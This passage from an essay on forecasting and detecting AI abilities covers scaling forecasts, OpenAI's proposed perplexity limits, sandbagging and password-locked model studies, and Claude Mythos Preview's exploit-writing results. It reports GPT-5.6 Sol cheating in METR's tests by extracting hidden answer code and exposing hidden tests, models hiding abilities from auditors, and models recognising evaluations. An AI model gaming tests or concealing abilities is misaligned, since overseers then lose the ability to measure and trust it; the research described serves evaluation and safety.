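Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. After finetuning models of three sizes, Snell and colleagues predicted that a Llama 2 model would most likely begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because no Llama 2 model was that large. The forecast puts the threshold about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, so a difference of 0.15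 nats corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large. An error of 0.1 nats, which would count as a success, could therefore put the size wrong by a factor of two or three, though many of the errors in the four tests were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

More fundamentally, the method needs a named task, a test for it and at least a few hundred training examples. It could be used to predict a known dangerous ability, such as writing malicious software, if someone prepared suitable examples, but not an ability nobody had thought of. Snell and colleagues also expect it to work less well when a task combines many skills, as an agent's work usually does. They don't know whether it applies to models with other architectures or to distilled models.

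They also don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the network that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability that was already there. If the second explanation is right, the small models in step 2 had the ability and prompting failed to show it.

### Comparing public models

Training a series of models is too expensive for most researchers, so Ruan and colleagues used existing public models from many developers. Because the same amount of compute produces a better model in some families than in others, they replaced compute with a measure of general ability, taken from the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

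They began with 77 base models from 21 families and their scores on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics and short programming tasks. As in the factor analyses of language models, a few underlying quantities explained nearly all the differences. The first component accounted for almost 80% of the variance and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

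S = θ · log C + ν

where S is a model's position on the component and each family has its own θ and ν. The score on a new task then depends on S in the same way for every family:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β · S + α

This is an S-shaped curve. If every tenfold increase in compute raises z by 1, successive scores might be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A researcher who tested only the first and fifth models would see a jump from 2% to 50%. When many public models are spread along the curve, the rise looks gradual, and researchers can estimate its later part from its beginning.

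To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2's seven-billion-parameter version (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predicting the two arithmetic tasks would have been trivial because so many of the 47 models could already do them, so for those tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed school mathematics from the inputs. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, and much better than predictions from compute.

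The method also worked for agents, systems that take many actions in a row to complete a task. On two collections of agent tests, Ruan and colleagues held back the best 10% of models and predicted their results from those of weaker models. The predictions for GPT-4 were close, and programming skill was especially important. However, they held back only two models on one collection and one on the other. In a third experiment, they predicted how much stronger models would gain on mathematics problems from writing out their reasoning first.

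Any researcher can find a curve that fits known results, so Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By 1 September, they had results for 20 later models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the formulas still predicted the scores well. This is better evidence than a fit to old data, and it is rare in this field.

But the check used information that a developer doesn't have before training. Placing a new model on the curve requires S, which comes from the model's scores on the eight benchmarks, so the model must already exist. The published formulas predicted some of a model's scores from its other scores. A developer planning a model would first have to estimate S from the planned compute, using earlier models in the same family, and any error in that estimate would carry over to the final prediction. A new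 training method could also change the relationship between S and compute.

Fitting an S-shaped curve also requires an assumption about where it will level off, because early in its rise, a curve that will stop at 30% looks much like one that will reach 100%. Ruan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by requiring the curve to span at least 80% of the scale. That requirement was reasonable for arithmetic, which some models could already do perfectly, but it is harder to justify for a task that no model has done.

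### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how loss has changed across the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep such figures secret. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

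Pachocki gives the loss L as log-perplexity, so perplexity is e^L, assuming natural logarithms. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A perplexity of 2 is like guessing a coin toss. The fourth column below is 1 divided by the perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
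|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The differences in loss look tiny because they are averages per token, but their effect compounds over a longer text. The newer model, at 0.76, has a loss 0.15 per token lower than GPT-4's. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, it therefore gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high as GPT-4 does.

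Pachocki thinks of pretraining as building a compressor. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text better can also store it in less space. GPT-3.5 needed about 1.43 bits per token, and the model with a loss of 0.76 nats needs about 1.10. He thinks pretraining creates latent abilities, which elicitation brings out. He expects the loss to remain informative for longer than any benchmark. Researchers could have learned nothing about GPT-2 from a test hard enough for current models, and most tests from GPT-2's time became too easy around GPT-4.

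Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. He writes that when it switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a Slack thread, including some to questions his colleagues had long thought about. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research, possibly as early as 2027, because that field also has a history of simple ideas that people missed for years. Models that improved pretraining would then lower the loss faster and so produce further abilities.

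He extrapolates from recent progress and expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects current ways of checking whether a model behaves as intended to work less well, and models to recognise more often when someone is testing them.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none will cross until they reach a definite safety milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He does not say what the first limit should be. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) points out that the post does not describe any other developer agreeing to the plan.

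The main attraction of such a limit is that it would not require anyone to predict particular abilities. However, the window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a very weak forecast because it does not specify any ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would appear to confirm it.

Pachocki himself lists four difficulties. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including the reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30.

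### Replies to Pachocki

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. Pachocki had already written of his own figures that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, but he and Yudkowsky draw different conclusions. Pachocki thinks a measure that has repeatedly preceded surprises is useful for deciding when to slow down, even if it can't be used to predict what the next surprise will be.

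Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports publishing the figures but objects that they leave out "at least half the picture". On OpenAI's graph, he sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the change to reasoning models. The loss began to fall quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

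Benchmark results support him. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2, and from 138 for GPT-4.5 to 159 for GPT-5.5. The loss hardly changed within either pair, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the fall in loss caused the jump in mathematics. Everything about these models improves over time, so any measure that improves with them will seem to predict new abilities. To separate the causes, OpenAI could give base models with different losses the same later training and test them on open problems. Pachocki's post does not describe such a test.

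Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph may result from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports this, thinks it is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small. One possible source of error is that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but about 1.01 per token. Such a change would make newer models look worse than they are, and might hide some real improvement in the years when the graph is almost flat.

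Microsoft avoided this problem when it published its own figure, because its models use the same tokenizer as OpenAI's and the figures are directly comparable. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies with different tokenizers could report the loss per byte of text instead, and said they would also need other test sets. He supported OpenAI's openness about its figures, but that does not amount to agreeing to a limit.

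A shared test set would not solve the problem that Lourie and colleagues found when they switched from ordinary text to code. A company that trains on more code, or on code in a similar style, may do better on OpenAI's files without having a model that is otherwise more capable. Pachocki similarly says that the training data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 make their loss on code a poor guide to their general abilities. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

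### The same argument in 2021

Yudkowsky's reply to Pachocki repeats an argument from five years earlier. In 2021, he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated whether AI would progress gradually. A commenter observed that GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of text used to test language models, was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend. GPT-3 was therefore less surprising than people thought.

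Another commenter answered with an imaginary dialogue between a sceptic and someone who forecasts AI by extrapolating the trend in perplexity. The sceptic asks at what loss a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster doesn't know. He can predict how much further perplexity will fall, but not when models will solve well-known benchmarks, how large they must be to learn from a few examples, or which ability will come next.

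Gwern Branwen wrote this dialogue, though people sometimes attribute it to Yudkowsky. The writer refers to "my scaling hypothesis writeup", which is Branwen's essay, and Yudkowsky's reply mentions the questions that "the Gwern voice" is asking. A later comment, in an online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, also quotes the passage and names Gwern. Branwen was objecting to treating a smooth loss as a forecast of what larger models could do. He did not doubt that they would improve, since he had argued in his essay that they would.

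Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had watched the same technology develop on several other planets could mark on the loss curve where each ability appears. People on Earth, he said, are seeing it happen for the first time, so they have the curve but don't know where on it each ability will appear.

Branwen challenged the first commenter to name anyone who had said in 2018 what GPT-2 would be able to do at its size, or that a model about ten times larger would learn from examples in its prompt. The commenter could not, but replied that this was a much more specific question than whether models would reach roughly GPT-3's level of performance, and that few people had made such specific predictions at all. The lack of correct predictions therefore doesn't show that the theory failed. The commenter also cited a Google chatbot for which perplexity had a nearly straight-line relationship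 with people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. Another participant compared the perplexity trend to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, from which engineers could tell that more progress was coming but not what people would build with it.

Both replies are reasonable, but they defend forecasts of general progress, and Branwen had asked about particular abilities. Some of his questions have since become easier, because Ruan and colleagues can often predict how well a stronger model will do on a task that has a good test. In the discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, one participant argued that a good hacking benchmark would allow the same kind of forecast for hacking. A critic replied that it is always easy to find a smooth score after the results are known, and asked what the smoother scores had predicted since. The formulas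 that Ruan and colleagues published in advance partly answer this, but they concern tasks that people had already identified.

Predicting which ability will come next has not become easier. Pachocki has far better data than the forecaster in the dialogue, including unpublished models and a private test set, but he gives the same answer about the next part of the curve.

### A steady index and unsteady abilities

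Averages over many benchmarks have been much more predictable. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. As a rough check, a line through its published scores for OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024) and GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) would have predicted 162.4 for 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's margin of error for that model is about three points either way, and the two models used to draw the line were chosen in hindsight.

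The trend line has been reliable while developers improved one kind of model, but no one could have predicted from it that reasoning models would make it steeper. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. A forecast that started from GPT-4 in March 2023 and assumed that rate would have given about 146 for June 2026, almost 17 points too low.

A correct forecast of the index also gives little information about any single ability. The index rose from 158.7 for GPT-5.5 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either value. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 20 times as high as GPT-5.5 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Part of the reason the index rises steadily is that it averages over many tests, so a jump on one test has little effect on it, just as learning one new skill has little effect on a language model's loss.

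## Why an ability can go unnoticed after training

Once a model is trained, its developer can test it directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it answers well on a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if some prompt would make it do so without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. An ability that a model possesses but doesn't exhibit will go unnoticed if the testers don't know a prompt that works.

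By this definition, one successful prompt can show that a model has an ability, but failed prompts can't rule it out, however many are tried. The definition also excludes abilities that would appear only after a little finetuning. That is reasonable when customers can only prompt a model, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can finetune it.

### Abilities without a suitable test

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had found that the model was far better than earlier ones at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. But no public test of this skill was hard enough to measure how much better, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Most existing tests required only a proof of concept, which shows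 that a flaw is real but not that an attacker could use it to do harm.

Researchers published two harder tests within about six weeks. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and checks for 16 capabilities between triggering a flaw and running any code the attacker chooses. All the models could trigger the flaws, so a test that stopped there would have shown little difference between them. Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached it, on two flaws, and only with its developer's own scaffolding. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by the intended route, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

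Finding flaws is a different skill from exploiting them, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that every existing test of finding flaws in source code is already too easy. Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. This rise is hard to interpret because either the new model or Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits for such searches may have caused it.

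Some evidence suggests that earlier models could already find many of these flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than searching a whole program for it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. So the skill may have been present for some time before anyone spent enough to notice it, even though companies and governments watch this field closely. Other fields may have no test at all, as Pachocki of OpenAI concedes about the abilities he expects next.

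### Prompts, tools and budgets

In the best-known case of weak elicitation, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to mathematical word problems (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). An OpenAI model that customers were already using then solved 78.7% of one set of problems, up from 17.7%, and 40.7% of a harder set, up from 10.4%. Anyone who had tested the same weights without that sentence would have underestimated the model's accuracy on these problems by a factor of about four. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so the sentence no longer adds much.

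*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, compares techniques for improving trained models by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain in score. Most of the techniques reviewed, which included prompting methods, tools and scaffolding, raised scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in compute would have, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Finetuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are old and come from tasks that suited each technique. Even so, Snell and colleagues' method could predict abilities across at most about a fourfold increase in compute, so the uncertainty about elicitation can be larger than the range of such forecasts.

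More recent estimates concern how long a model may work on a task. Evaluators usually set a limit in tokens, and an agent that reaches it fails. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The Decoder reports a gain of around 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

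These gains would matter less if they levelled off, because evaluators could then raise the budget until the score stopped moving. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds no such plateau. The scores instead follow a pattern of roughly this form:

score = a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same amount, b. If an agent completes 10 steps of an attack with 1 million tokens and 13 with 10 million, it should complete about 16 with 100 million. A test result of this kind therefore shows what a model can do at a particular budget. A government that can spend more than the evaluators did would get better results from the same model, and so would an ordinary user once tokens become cheaper. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which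 AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

The software around a model, called the harness, also affects its scores. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed only because of the harness, and an even better harness may exist.

### When the tests are too short

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it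 had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

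The underlying problem is that METR's collection has few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the length of the task, H is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model solves 90% of four-hour tasks and four of five 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 171 hours. If the model had solved three of the five instead, the horizon would be about 22 hours. METR's real estimate is steadier because it fits the curve to all the tasks, but a strong model solves most of the short ones, so the few long ones have a large effect on the estimate. Deciding whether two or three attempts count as cheating can change the result several-fold.

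It isn't obvious which rule is right, either. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability. Cheating also shows that the model can find weaknesses in a test environment, a skill the time horizon does not measure.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge most models, but the long-term trend can't help identify a model that has departed from it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

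Tests that are too easy can also hide differences between models. In early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models scored close to the maximum on many of the cybersecurity tests and looked about equal. According to Epoch AI, newer and harder tests showed a large gap in exploit writing. Some of the early comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

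Evaluators can't normally tell how much of a model's ability they have missed, because they don't know its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained *password-locked* models, which do a task well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They measured the model's full ability with the password, then measured how much of that ability they could recover without the password.

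The experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice exams of MMLU. Most of the locked models had about seven billion parameters, and the weaker model they imitated usually had one billion. For tasks with long answers, finetuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. On explaining mistakes in code, finetuning on the reference answers never reached the score that the models got with the password.

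Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance on every branch. But examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did not help much.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but stayed well below their real level, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by finetuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, so that test supports weaker conclusions.

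If nobody can write good examples but a program can recognise a right answer, testers can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the model generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It worked badly for mathematics when the model had learned to imitate a one-billion-parameter model that could hardly do mathematics, because there were almost no right answers to reward. A model with a 10% success rate would produce about 64 right answers per round, while one with a 0.01% success rate would produce about three in all 50 rounds, each in a training batch with 63 wrong ones.

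Greenblatt and colleagues inserted the lock by finetuning, which often makes only shallow changes. When they trained small models with the lock from the start, unlocking still worked but took two to four times as many examples. A naturally hidden ability might be harder to reach, since the researchers had trained these models to be good at the task before hiding that ability.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues used a lock that was harder to remove in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only finetuning could recover it on a programming task.

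In both studies, the researchers knew that something was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged (concealed an ability) on certain tests, and another team had to work out which ones. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they raised their score to two out of five, still below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

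But finetuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the testers couldn't use the improvement to identify the sandbagging ones. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to identify them, and can finetune every model before testing it and take the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend something similar for now, but they caution that their locks may be easier to undo than natural sandbagging would be. The experiment also involved only one team of testers and ten models, including those from a practice round.

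All of these remedies need either a correct example or a reliable way to recognise one. Evaluators have both for school mathematics but may have neither for a task that no person can do, where an unknown ability would be most surprising. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

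In March 2026, Anthropic's security researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this was no longer true of their newest model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29.

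Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a scale of one to five, where five means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

The model scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's older tests, so the researchers had it search real software for unknown flaws, which it couldn't have memorised from its training data. It found thousands that Anthropic considers serious, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, and an evaluator who tried only a few would almost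 certainly have missed it.

Outsiders could not yet check most of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so that it could later prove it had them at the time. Security professionals Anthropic hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

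Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Nobody set the skill as a goal, but it is close to skills that Anthropic did pursue. Anthropic trains its models heavily on programming, and improving a model's ability to repair flaws also improves its ability to exploit them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's tests soon afterwards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI also sees such skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress. The similar result from a second company supports that view, although both companies concentrate on programming.

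AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

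Complete success appeared suddenly here, while the average number of steps completed rose less sharply. We would expect this in a task where every step has to succeed. If the steps were independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step to have a 30% chance of finishing all 32. With a rate of 93%, it would finish only one attempt in ten.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected company. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed both simulations.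 Epoch AI puts the newer version's success rate on the industrial one at 3 in 10.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could do on their own was doubling every 8 months by AISI's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. At those rates, tasks would be 2.8 and 5.9 times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster one. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

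This case is somewhat encouraging because Anthropic discovered the ability before general release and restricted access in response. It had given earlier models the same tests, so it could tell a large change from a small one. It had also expected progress in this direction. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues recalled the company's warning from the previous autumn that progress in this field could become quite fast. AISI had been building harder tests since 2023 and had one ready that no model had yet completed.

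However, nobody had predicted the size of the jump, and within a month the researchers' description of the previous model was a poor guide to the next one. Conditions were also unusually favourable. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a standard program can automatically confirm whether such an error is real, and partly because they had long experience with them. An evaluator looking for an unexpected skill at manipulating people, for example, would have no such program, and grading mistakes could hide a jump of the same size. The case is therefore good evidence that testing can catch an unplanned ability in a field where experts are already looking and answers are easy to check, but weak evidence about any other field.

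### When people disregard the result

Evaluators can also measure an ability correctly but fail to convince anyone that it matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Among those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

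Yudkowsky thinks that people in such a situation look at each other for signs of worry while trying to appear calm themselves, so each concludes that the others see no danger. A fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks nothing will do the same for general AI. However impressive a result is, respectable people will still be able to say that general AI is decades away, and anyone who acts on the result will risk looking foolish.

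Yudkowsky adds that even the inventors of a technology can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do with AI within two years, and they were slow to answer. If experts can't say what will remain impossible for two years, he argues, their feeling that general AI is far off is weak evidence that it is.

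Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that real fire alarms work mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard them. She also thinks it misleading to suppose that a group must stay paralysed until it gets one unmistakable signal. People have responded to other large risks without an alarm, as evidence accumulated and worrying became more respectable. Embarrassment about seeming afraid is a matter of degree, and people can deliberately reduce it, for instance by agreeing in advance how to respond to a given event.

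The response to Mythos Preview gives each of them some support. Anthropic's test results led it to withhold the model from general sale and led many organisations to search their own software for flaws, though there was no agreement on how close general AI was. This is much what Grace would expect. But the results did not settle even the argument about cybersecurity. Epoch AI describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable and had caused no catastrophe. Their suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic sells the model and a reputation for power may help sales. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model found more advanced problems in his program than earlier tools had.

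People also disregard results because they have long tended to discount a task once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. For decades, many people considered chess a test of high intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people commonly said that the machine was only searching through moves very quickly.

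That judgement was partly right. A chess engine can only play chess, so chess turned out to be a poor test of general ability, and people learned this by building a machine that passed it. Revising one's opinion of a test is reasonable when the machine's method shows that the test measured something narrower than expected, but less so when nobody has examined the method and the only evidence against the test is that a machine passed it. One safeguard is to write down beforehand what a given score would mean, as ARC Prize did for its games.

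Whether a machine is really intelligent hardly matters if it has a dangerous ability. If an AI agent takes over a company's network, the company is harmed just as much if the agent did it by combining familiar techniques.
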